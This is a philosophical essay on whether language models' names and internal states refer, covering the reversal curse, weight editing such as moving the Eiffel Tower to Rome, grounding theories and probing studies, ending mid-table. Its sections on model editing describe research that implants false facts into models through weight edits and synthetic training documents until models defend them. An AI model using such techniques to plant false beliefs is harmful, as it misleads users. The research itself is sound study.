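A model that has a fact may be able to retrieve it from one name but not from another. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on statements about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version was then right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For other celebrities in the same training data, the statements put the name first. The model was right about these 50% of the time when given the name, and never when given the description. Given one of these descriptions, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

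Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, but it could name the child of those parents only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the problem is in retrieving facts from the weights.

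Newer models do much better on reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete a fact in its original context, then asked about it in both directions. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5, released in 2025, recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason before answering reduced the gap from nine percentage points to two. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models usually store the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

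Changes to the training data help too. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly equal accuracy in both directions after training on both orders. It attributes the original failure to models processing text from left to right, not to a failure to understand that one relation is the inverse of another. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained in ways that overcome the problem and found that they seemed to store each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction.

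This resembles the case of Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus. An ancient astronomer who used both names didn't know they belonged to one planet, but if someone had told him, he could have gone from either name to the other. GPT-3's failure was stranger because its training included the sentence connecting Hawthorne with "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", and it still could not get from the name to the description. The Tom Cruise example is less like the Venus case, since it involves two people and a relation between them.

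Such gaps are awkward for the description theory. GPT-4 readily names Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it may produce nothing that distinguishes her from other women. If the theory counts only information the model can retrieve at the time, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" refers to her in the first conversation and perhaps to nobody in the second. A description theorist could count everything the model has stored, but would then have to explain why information the model can't retrieve from her name belongs to that name. On the causal theory, the name refers to her in both conversations because people used it for her in the text the model learned from.

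Uriah Hawthorne, on the other hand, does not exist. GPT-4 made up the celebrities for the experiment. After training on about 3,000 short documents, GPT-3 could still answer many questions about such people, as long as the questions followed the order of the training statements. The amount of information a model can retrieve under a name is therefore a poor guide to whether the name refers, since there can be plenty under a name with no bearer and almost none under the name of a real person like Barnhorst.

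### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Researchers can also deliberately make a model wrong about something. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first located where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, retrieves a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the activations for the name. Over 1,000 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original activations one at a time. The most effective early ones were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, where restoring one recovered up to 8.7 points on average.

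Each layer of the model contains a small network that processes every token separately, and Meng and colleagues treated one weight matrix in it, W, as a memory. When W receives a vector k that identifies the Space Needle, it returns a vector that carries information about the building. They searched for a vector v that would make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", and replaced W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The matrix C summarises which input vectors occur in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to the difference between v and the old output, Wk. The new matrix returns exactly v for the Space Needle and changes the output for other things as little as possible. On a standard set of facts, models edited in this way gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but the edits work in only one direction, much like the facts in the reversal experiments.

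Placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome is a common example of such an edit. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses it to show human raters how to judge longer passages by an edited model. A passage that calls the Tower a symbol of Italian culture is consistent with the new fact. The raters also judge a passage about a related subject, such as the Champ de Mars, the park beside the Tower in Paris, because a model that has only learned to write "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" may still describe the Tower as standing there.

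Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far false facts spread through a model. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods: instructions in the prompt, edits to the weights, and further training on 40,000 documents that another model had written as if the fact were true. One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Weight edits did badly, often implanting one consequence of a fact and missing others. Instructions affected the model's answers to indirect questions, but the model often gave up the false claim when challenged.

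Training on documents usually worked much better. A model trained that way used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and defended that temperature over four rounds of argument with another model. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. But the method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

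These differences help decide whether a model has anything like a belief that the Tower is in Rome, or only writes the sentence when asked where the Tower is. They do not affect whether the sentence is false. Luke's message would be false even if he had copied it from the article without believing it. Likewise, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is false whether the edit that produced it was shallow or deep, as long as "The Eiffel Tower" still refers to the Tower.

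On the causal theory, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome probably still refers to the Tower when it uses the name, even though there is no such tower in Rome. The edit changes what the model writes about the Tower's location, but it does not remove the model's connection to the people who used the name before. Koch's account, which relies on the purpose of a model's design, gives the same answer, because the researchers want to change what the model writes about the Tower, not to introduce a new name that sounds the same.

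To preserve the subject, Meng and colleagues also penalised changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a" when they searched for v. They describe this as protecting the model's understanding of the subject's "essence". But the penalty would only keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower. Tokyo Tower is a tower too, so this could not show that the model was still talking about the one in Seattle.

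On the cluster version of the description theory, the model is also wrong about the Tower, as long as the edit is small. If the model still associates "Eiffel Tower" with Gustave Eiffel, wrought iron and the exhibition of 1889, the tower in Paris fits most of that information, so the name still refers to it despite the false location. But suppose researchers went on to replace everything the model associates with the name, so that the model described a red and white tower in Tokyo that opened in 1958. The cluster theory would then imply that the model's "Eiffel Tower" refers to Tokyo Tower and that its description is correct, whereas on the causal theory the model would be wrong about the Eiffel Tower in every respect. This case parallels Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt, and people who accept his judgement there will probably accept the causal theory's answer here.

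Even on the causal theory, enough new use can change a name's reference, as happened with "Madagascar". If people working with the edited model began calling a real tower in Rome the "Eiffel Tower", and later text about that tower became the main source of what models wrote under that name, the name might come to refer to it. Cappelen and Dever's theory allows for this most directly, because it ties a name's reference to the dominant source of the information associated with the name. The documents that Slocum and colleagues used differ from such text because they describe no real thing to which a name could transfer.

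Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that "Eiffel Tower" has no reference even in an unedited model, so for them the choice does not arise. Piantadosi and Hill would say that the term's role has changed a little, because it now connects with Rome instead of Paris. That seems to describe the edit correctly, but it doesn't settle which tower the sentence is about.

Edited models give some further evidence that their words still refer to the same things after editing. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3 edited to say that the official language of Japan is Swedish. While reasoning about a related question, the model recalled the edited fact and then wrote that "in reality" the language is Japanese. The second claim corrects the first only if "Japan" stands for the same country in both. In another example, the model had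 learned the false claim that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American millionaire, was married to the film director Vishal Bhardwaj. It repeated this but then described Thaw's partner as a woman who was "an actress or a model", which fits his actual wife, Evelyn Nesbit. The model had evidently kept the old information about Thaw alongside the new. It is less clear whom "she" refers to, since the false name and the true description belong to different people.

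### Detecting new mistakes

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that whether an edited model can find out that it is wrong about the Eiffel Tower is a separate question from whether its words refer. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that models' states have content and their words refer, and asks what else is needed to detect and repair a new error. His answer concerns what he calls an arrangement, which is a model together with any records, tools, sensors or human reviewers that can affect its output on a particular task.

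If workers dismantled the Eiffel Tower tomorrow, a model without access to new information would still write that it stands in Paris, and this would be a false statement about the Tower. The model's training text reflects many corrections people made, for example by checking maps or visiting the place. Reynolds calls the influence of such corrections derivative answerability. It can make a model accurate about many things, but it can't correct the model's output about events after training. Live answerability requires a current route from the facts to the output, such as a web search or a camera. Reynolds thinks even derivative answerability requires more than a causal chain. A model trained on propaganda is causally linked to what people wrote about the world, but whoever revised that text may have corrected it for its effect on readers rather than its truth.

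What Reynolds calls corrective control also requires more than a live route. He lists five conditions. Information about the relevant fact must reach the arrangement, and the arrangement must be able to register when its output disagrees with that information. The check must not repeat the error it is supposed to catch. The disagreement must be specific enough to show what needs changing, and it must be able to lead to an improvement in time. His example is a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the thermometer has drifted. If everyone ignores the alerts, the arrangement meets the first four conditions but fails the last.

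By this standard, Qwen3's return to Japanese was a limited achievement. The model compared an edited fact with older information in its own weights, and the older information happened to be right. The same process could not have detected a change in Japan's official language last week. Features for familiar names would probably not help either, because "Japan" and "Eiffel Tower" are familiar whether or not the stored information about them is true. If a user corrects the model, it may give the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next user may get the old error.

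Reynolds applies the distinction to Izzy and the octopus, two examples that philosophers usually cite for opposite conclusions about reference. Both depend on people's messages, so neither can correct a mistake that those messages don't reveal. If this is right, Mandelkern and Linzen's claim that Izzy refers to Peano is compatible with Bender and Koller's claim that something important is missing from the octopus's situation.

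Reynolds also predicts, for example, that in a medical setting, searching published guidelines should help a model answer questions about recommended treatment, but not questions that depend on a new measurement of the patient. He proposes this experiment but does not run it, and he acknowledges that the simpler theory that models do better with more relevant information might predict the same result. The distinction between reference and corrective control does not depend on the outcome. A text-only model's statement about the dismantled Tower would be false because it was about the Tower, and the model would have no way to discover that it was false.

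## Do a model's internal states stand for things or only for words?

On the causal theory, a model's "Peano" refers to Peano because of the history of the name, not because of anything inside the model. We can therefore infer very little from the word's reference about the activation that produced it. When a printing press prints "Peano", the name refers to him, but no part of the press stands for him. A model is far more complicated than a press, but someone could agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that a model's words can refer and still think that its activations stand only for words, or for nothing.

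Conversely, a philosopher who thinks that words can't refer without a speaker's intention could deny that a model's "Peano" refers and still accept that one of its internal states is about Peano.

A state's content is what the state is about. An activation pattern is an internal representation if it carries content and the model uses it as carrying that content. Researchers usually name a feature after the subject of the text that activates it, so they might call one the "grapefruit feature". The online essay *What the hell is a representation anyway* points out that "feature" sometimes means the direction inside the network and sometimes the property in the world. Philosophers call the state that represents something the vehicle, to distinguish it from the content. An experiment can show that a vehicle exists even when the label "grapefruit" is still only a guess about its content.

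### The word, the belief and the fruit

A feature that is active whenever a text discusses grapefruit covaries with the word "grapefruit" and the words near it. It also covaries with the beliefs about grapefruit that led people to write those words, and with the fruit itself, the source of most of those beliefs. The problem of depth is to determine how far back along this chain the feature's content lies. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) raises this problem by asking whether a model's activation patterns represent "grapefruits and governments" or only linguistic objects.

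What counts as an error depends on what the internal state is about. Doctors learned only around 1990 that grapefruit juice can raise certain medicines to dangerous levels in the blood. A model trained only on text from before 1980 would probably say that a patient could take one of these medicines with the juice. The state behind this answer is inaccurate if it is about the fruit, but accurate if it is about what people believed at the time or which words went together in the training text.

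Measuring correlations more carefully would not settle whether a model's states stand for things or only for words. Let F be a fact about the fruit, B what people believe about it, T the text they write and A the activation. If the fruit affects the text only through people's beliefs, and the model receives only the text, these form a chain, F → B → T → A. Information theory then implies that I(A;F) ≤ I(A;B) ≤ I(A;T), where I(X;Y) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The activation therefore cannot carry more information about the fruit than about the beliefs, or more about the beliefs than about the text. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, a model's states would always be about text.

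But the same reasoning applies to people. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the causal path from a dog to the brain of someone who sees it runs through reflected light and an image on the retina. The brain state carries at least as much information about the image as about the dog, yet we think it represents the dog. They add a related difficulty from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light causes the same brain state, correlation gives us no reason to say the state represents dogs and is mistaken about the horse. It might instead represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and then it would not be mistaken.

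### What a state was selected to do

Teleosemantics tries to solve these problems by tying content to function, so that a state represents what it was selected to carry information about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function.

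The standard example of a representation is a state in a frog's brain that makes it snap at passing flies. Frogs' ancestors did well because the state carried information about flies, so in today's frogs it represents flies. If a pebble triggers it, the state is in error. The theory also explains why the state is not just about light on the retina, since responding to that light helped frogs eat only when it came from a fly. But flies, food and small dark moving things went together in the frogs' past, so philosophers still disagree about which of them the state represents.

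### Five kinds of grounding

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the most developed teleosemantic account of language models. Its title comes from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to more characters, and it seems that the learner could keep looking them up forever without finding out what any of them stand for. A language model works with vectors instead of symbols, but the vectors could be just as disconnected from the world. The vector grounding problem is to explain how vectors could refer to things without depending on anyone interpreting them.

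Coelho Mollo and Millière find that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations. A representation of dogs has sensorimotor grounding if the system links it to an image of a dog or a memory of stroking one, relational grounding if the system links it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry", and epistemic grounding if the system links it to entries in a database. Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure they are using "dog" in the same way. These four relations connect representations with each other, so they don't explain how any representation connects with dogs. Explaining that requires the fifth relation, referential grounding, which connects a representation with the thing itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of relations to other expressions.

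On their account, referential grounding has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution or learning must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful to the system. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both conditions. Their responses can also be wrong, as when an optical illusion makes people see a triangle whose sides nobody has drawn.

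The condition about information is fairly easy for a model to meet. The people who write the text deal with the world, so the text carries information about it. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what they have heard and read, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no reason to treat models differently. Grindrod agrees that people often rely on such indirect links. The remaining difference is that a text-only model has only indirect links.

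The condition about selection is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting tokens correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting tokens the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also acquire ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens and which may concern the world.

### Training for accuracy

Their main argument concerns preference training, in which developers adjust a model according to people's judgements of its answers. They describe a simplified case in which judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, then adjusts the weights to reduce −log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). Here r₁ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's current probability under the model to its probability before this training, and r₂ is the same for the rejected answer.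 The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. The whole expression falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process preserves certain internal states because the information they carry about the world helps the model produce true answers. Those states therefore have the function of tracking the world. A model can have them and still make things up, just as a frog that sometimes snaps at pebbles can still represent flies.

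Grindrod objects that this kind of further training, called fine-tuning, is fairly marginal. Models are already impressive before it, so it would be odd if it gave their states content they had lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states have content, since quite simple animals have states with content. This is a good reply, but it has the strange consequence that a grapefruit feature might come through preference training almost unchanged and yet go from being about words to being about fruit.

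Feathers offer some precedent. They probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly, and they could have acquired the new function before their structure changed much. But natural selection did act on feathers for flight. If judges compare answers about history and tax law, training may never preserve a state because of the information it carries about grapefruit. Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise this limit and apply their argument only to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy.

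### What prediction alone might select

More tentatively, they argue that pre-training can sometimes be enough. People can describe any situation in enormously many ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation needs far less capacity than one that memorises the sentences. A model's predictions can also be used to compress text. If the model assigns probability p to the next token, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and three bits for an eighth. Pre-training minimises the sum of these quantities, apart from a constant factor, so the model that predicts a text best also compresses it best.

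Their chief example is a small network trained on move lists from the board game Othello, which developed states that track the board and affect its predictions. They also mention tasks set by examples in the prompt. If a prompt pairs several colour words with the numbers a screen uses to display those colours, the right number for "cyan" depends on the colour itself. They make no general claim for pre-training outside such restricted settings.

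Their caution seems right, because a game record differs from text about fruit. The rules and earlier moves fix the position on the board, whatever anyone thinks it is. Text written about grapefruit before 1980 depended on what people believed, so its most compact summary would include the belief that the juice is harmless with any medicine. The argument from compression therefore gives a reason to expect states that track something beyond the words, but it does not show whether they track the fruit or people's beliefs about it.

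### Why a camera or a body is not enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body for its internal states to stand for things, since a text-only model can meet both their conditions through preference training. They also hold that having a camera or a body is not enough.

One of their examples is CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learns to match photographs with captions. Training makes the vectors for a photograph and its caption more similar, and the vectors for mismatched pairs less similar. This gives CLIP sensorimotor grounding by linking word vectors to image vectors, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear pressure on CLIP to track anything beyond what the matching requires. In SayCan, another example, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and separate software moves a robot. Nobody trained the language model further on whether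 the robot succeeded, so the robot's movements could not give the model's states new functions.

The case is different when training depends on what the robot achieves. In a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from combinations of images, language and records of a robot's movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot produce a particular result in the world. A state that helps a robot grip a grapefruit has a function that involves the fruit, because the grip fails if the state misrepresents its size.

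Their verdict on CLIP is less convincing. They call its case doubtful because its training rewards only matching images with text. But pre-training rewards only predicting tokens, and they think that can select for states about the world. Tracking the fruit in the picture may be the most efficient way to match a photograph with "half a grapefruit on a plate". The depth problem is also less severe for photographs, because light from the fruit forms the image without depending on anyone's beliefs.

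### Co-occurrence statistics and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's activations and features represent statistics about which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of a model's output. On this view, neither stage produces states that are about the world.

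The point about ratings is a serious challenge to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Their formula for preference training contains the probabilities of two answers and a record of which one the judge preferred, but nothing about whether either answer is true. If judges in 1980 had compared a warning about grapefruit juice with an assurance that it was harmless, they would probably have preferred the assurance, and training would have strengthened the states that produced it. When people's beliefs differ from the facts, training rewards answers that match the beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, similarly argues that a model's history of selection gets its connection with the world from human raters. He says teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to feed and flee. A frog that snaps at a pebble gets no food, whatever anyone believes about the pebble.

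But a state can represent something other than what training rewards. Evolution preserved the frog's state because frogs that had it left more offspring, yet the state represents flies, not offspring. On a teleosemantic theory, what a state represents depends on the information that enabled it to contribute to success. Even if success for a model is a judge's approval, a state could contribute to it by carrying information about grapefruit. Judges mostly approve of true statements about grapefruit, usually because they have learned that the statements are true. Similarly, a schoolgirl's geography marks depend on what her teacher believes about Peru, but we don't conclude that her thoughts are about those beliefs.

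The comparison with the schoolgirl is imperfect, since she had thoughts about places before she took the class. It also doesn't prove that the model's states are about the fruit, because the model would also win approval by using information about people's beliefs, even where those beliefs are false. The argument from ratings therefore leaves open whether the states are about the fruit or about people's beliefs, though it somewhat favors the second on subjects where judges are often wrong.

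Developers also now train models on more than ratings. For programming tasks, they can run the model's code and reward programs that pass a set of tests. People choose the tests, but their beliefs don't make a program pass. This training could therefore select states that are about what programs do, though it would not select states that are about grapefruit.

The claim about pre-training has a similar gap. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that predicting tokens is all a model does from the fact that it was pre-trained to predict them. A teleosemanticist has a better reason than most to connect content with training, so the claim about co-occurrence is not simply this fallacy. But it still needs an argument that a state was useful for prediction because it carried information about words, and not about what the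 words describe.

It is also unclear how an activation could represent a statistic of the training text, because the activation changes from one prompt to the next while the statistic stays the same. Perhaps the activation represents that words like "juice" and "citrus" are likely to follow in the current passage. That would make sense of the proposal, but those words may be likely because the passage is about grapefruit.

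*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have abilities that matter in the world without having states that are about the world, at least when the ability is understanding. If so, a model could understand a question about grapefruit juice even if none of its states stood for grapefruit.

### Word vectors

The proposal about co-occurrence works best for an older and simpler kind of system. Fintan Mallory, in a talk listed by Umeå University, began applying teleosemantics to language models with Word2Vec, a 2013 algorithm that produces one vector, called an embedding, for each word. In a common version of Word2Vec, each word w has a vector v(w), and a second vector u(w) for its role as a neighbour of other words. Training increases the dot product of v(w) and u(c) when the words w and c occur near each other in the text, and decreases it for k randomly chosen words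 per real neighbour. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the ideal result is

v(w) · u(c) = log [P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k.

P(w,c) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(w)P(c) is what it would be if they occurred independently. "Grapefruit" and "juice" get a high value because they occur together much more often than they would by chance. The formula uses only the probabilities of words in text, so it can be computed whether or not grapefruit exist.

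In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. He also classes embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. A fire alarm, for example, means both that there is a fire and that people should leave. Mallory distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so a single vector may carry more than one kind of content.

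The result may not extend to the later layers of a modern model, whose activations for "grapefruit" depend on the surrounding passage. In the blog post *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory himself warns against looking for a single kind of representation in a network. He distinguishes what a model stores in its weights from what its activations carry, and suggests that directions in the vector space and distances between activations can both have content. So a model's first layer could hold facts about words while a later layer held something about the situation under discussion.

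### What the whole model is a model of

Some philosophers start from the word "model" instead. A map represents a city and an equation can represent a pendulum, so it makes sense to ask what a language model represents. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, compares three accounts of what determines what a model represents. A model might represent whatever it resembles, but then a badly inaccurate map of Lisbon would not be a map of Lisbon. It might represent whatever its users intend, but then using a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels would make it a map of Brussels. Or what it represents might depend on norms for its appropriate use, set by its makers or by established practice. A map of Lisbon could then be inaccurate or misused and still be a map of Lisbon.

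Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers construct. They remove texts that contain insults, rate the quality of others by how closely they resemble sources like Wikipedia, and then train the model on people's judgements, so the model does not represent English as people write it. On his view, someone who talks with a chatbot is taking part in a fiction in which their own imagination plays a central role. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, defends the related view that language models are models of the texts developers trained them on.

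These are claims about the whole model, so they don't settle what its parts represent. A phrase book for travellers is a guide to appropriate things to say, but the phrases in it are about trains and doctors. Similarly, if Ruyant is right, a language model as a whole might represent appropriate text while some of its states represent grapefruit. The earlier claim about ratings conflicts more directly with Coelho Mollo and Millière, because it concerns the same activations they discuss.

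### When a model satisfies every theory

The choice of theory may not matter if language models satisfy all the candidates. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation. On their account, the model's states carry information about the world and help cause its output, and the model reasons with them in ways familiar from human reasoning. The relations among the states also mirror relations among things, and training selected the states somewhat as evolution selects traits. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) is more cautious about the mirroring, treating it as a possible source of content about the world for a text-only model.

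Goldstein and Levinstein cite experimental results for each condition, and these results are good evidence against the view that a model's activations are meaningless numbers. They are weaker evidence about which of several things an activation represents. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, for example, a state carries the information that p if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of p is 1. A single activation can carry the information that a text is about grapefruit, that its writer was thinking about grapefruit, and that certain words are likely to follow. It can also cause the output in the same way whichever of these it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question what exactly in the world a model represents.

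### Functions without histories

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* rejects the idea that training history fixes content. The paper points out that AI systems are artefacts, and that an artefact normally gets its function from what people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", even if its developers trained it only to predict tokens.

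Nobody designs individual features, so the paper also has to explain how they get functions. Its example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the paper, forming the plates was still the minerals' function because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Likewise, a feature has the function of carrying information about grapefruit if that is how it helps the chatbot give true answers about grapefruit, and it misrepresents if it fails to carry that information.

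The paper argues that the deployment account suits people who study models' internals, because they mostly want to know why a system fails at its present job, and its training may have favoured something else. On this account, if a hospital used the model trained on old text to advise patients today, its answer about grapefruit juice would clearly be a failure, although nothing in its training would have counted it as one. A model whose weights were arranged by chance, with no history of training, could also have content as soon as somebody used it. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that such a model would have no content until further training gave it some.

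The drawback is that content now changes with use. A linguist could use the same model to study which words people wrote near "grapefruit" before 1980, and the feature would be accurate for her purpose. If she and the hospital used the model at the same moment, one feature would have two contents, one accurate and one wrong. That may be acceptable for an artefact, since a heavy book can also be a doorstop. But Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to find content that does not depend on how people interpret the system.

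The feature that researchers label "grapefruit" may stand for something other than a word, a belief or a fruit. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because models learn under pressures unlike those that shaped human concepts. For example, the feature might also be active on mentions of tonic water, marmalade and strong black coffee, and help the model predict talk of anything bitter that people choose to consume. English has no common word for that category, and "grapefruit" would describe it poorly even if the feature were about things in the world.

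## Does a map-like structure inside a model settle what it is a map of?

It is hard to tell from a single activation pattern whether it stands for grapefruit, a word, or some category that people don't have. The relations among many patterns may be more informative. Someone who knows Venice can recognise an untitled plan of it from the way the streets and canals join. Likewise, if a model's activations for city names lay at the same relative distances as the cities themselves, that might be a reason to think the activations stand for the cities.

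Philosophers call a match of this kind a structural correspondence. It is a mapping f that assigns a thing to each internal state and preserves certain relations. Let R be a relation among the states and S a relation among the things. The mapping preserves the relation if, for any two states a and b,

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

R and S can be very different relations. For example, a might lie further than b along some direction in activation space exactly when the person f(a) died later than the person f(b). For distances to match, the distance between a and b must always be the same multiple of the distance between f(a) and f(b). Real matches are approximate, so researchers measure how close they are.

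In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams argues that a structural match between a model's states and the world is not enough to make those states represent anything, because such matches are too easy to find. The model must also exploit the match, which means roughly that it succeeds at some task because the match holds.

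### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside the Llama 2 models. They gave a model the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for the death years of 37,539 historical figures and for places in New York City. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. On names not used in the fitting, the largest model scored 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.84 for years of death and only 0.36 for New York, where many of the places are obscure.

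A probe can produce a good map even if the model records only which country each place is in. The probe is trained on true coordinates, so it could learn to put every French town in the middle of France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe repeatedly, leaving out one country each time. The average error on places in the missing country was 0.16, compared with 0.07 when the probe was trained on other places in that country and 0.5 for guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model itself had learned some of the geometry.

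Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors from systems such as Word2Vec. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Llama 2 did considerably better, but mostly because it was better at sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. Within a country or century, neither method reliably ordered the places or people. Another set of fixed vectors, one for each Wikipedia article, did as well as the smallest Llama 2 model on years of death.

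Barenholtz concludes that decoding alone cannot distinguish a representation of a place's location from associations among words. The model may still have a map. But people write about neighbouring places in similar terms, mentioning the same languages, customs and weather, so the statistics of the text have a map-like structure too. Because the activations match both the statistics and the geography, a probe for latitude cannot show which of the two they are a map of.

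### Translating between models

Different models also share structure with one another. An embedding model turns a passage of text into one vector, and two such models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a translator between such models. They trained it on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages, so no passage appeared in both sets.

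The translator converts both sets of vectors into a shared space and back out. Training rewards it for producing vectors that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's own, for recovering the original vector after a round trip, and for preserving the similarities between pairs of vectors.

Jha and colleagues then translated vectors for new passages, in batches of 8,192. They counted a translation as correct if the target model's vector closest to it was the one for the same passage. Across 20 combinations of source and target model, the translator's accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%. In 14 of them, untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

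This is strong evidence that the models arrange passages in similar ways, since the translator had little other information to use. But the two sets of training passages were similar, because both came from a single collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. Jha and colleagues also assume that whoever uses the translator knows what language the hidden texts are in. When they tried the same translators on medical records, accuracy fell to 1% for one pair of models. It stayed at 100% for only two pairs, and in each of those the models' vectors were already similar before translation. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

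Agreement between two models also doesn't show that their common structure matches anything in the world. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) give the example of "dragon", whose vector is close to those for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, although there are no dragons. Some researchers say that models agree because they are all converging on the structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp reject the strongest version of this claim and point out that people living on Earth produced all the data, which may explain some of the agreement.

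### Four towns and four spoons

Even a perfect match can leave open which internal state goes with which thing. Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie at the corners of a rectangle, in that order. A and B are two miles apart, and B and C are one mile apart. A model has four internal points, p, q, r and s, arranged in a rectangle of the same shape. There are 24 ways to assign the towns to the points, and four of them preserve every distance:

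| Assignment | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | C | D |
| Flipped left to right | B | A | D | C |
| Flipped top to bottom | D | C | B | A |
| Turned halfway round | C | D | A | B |

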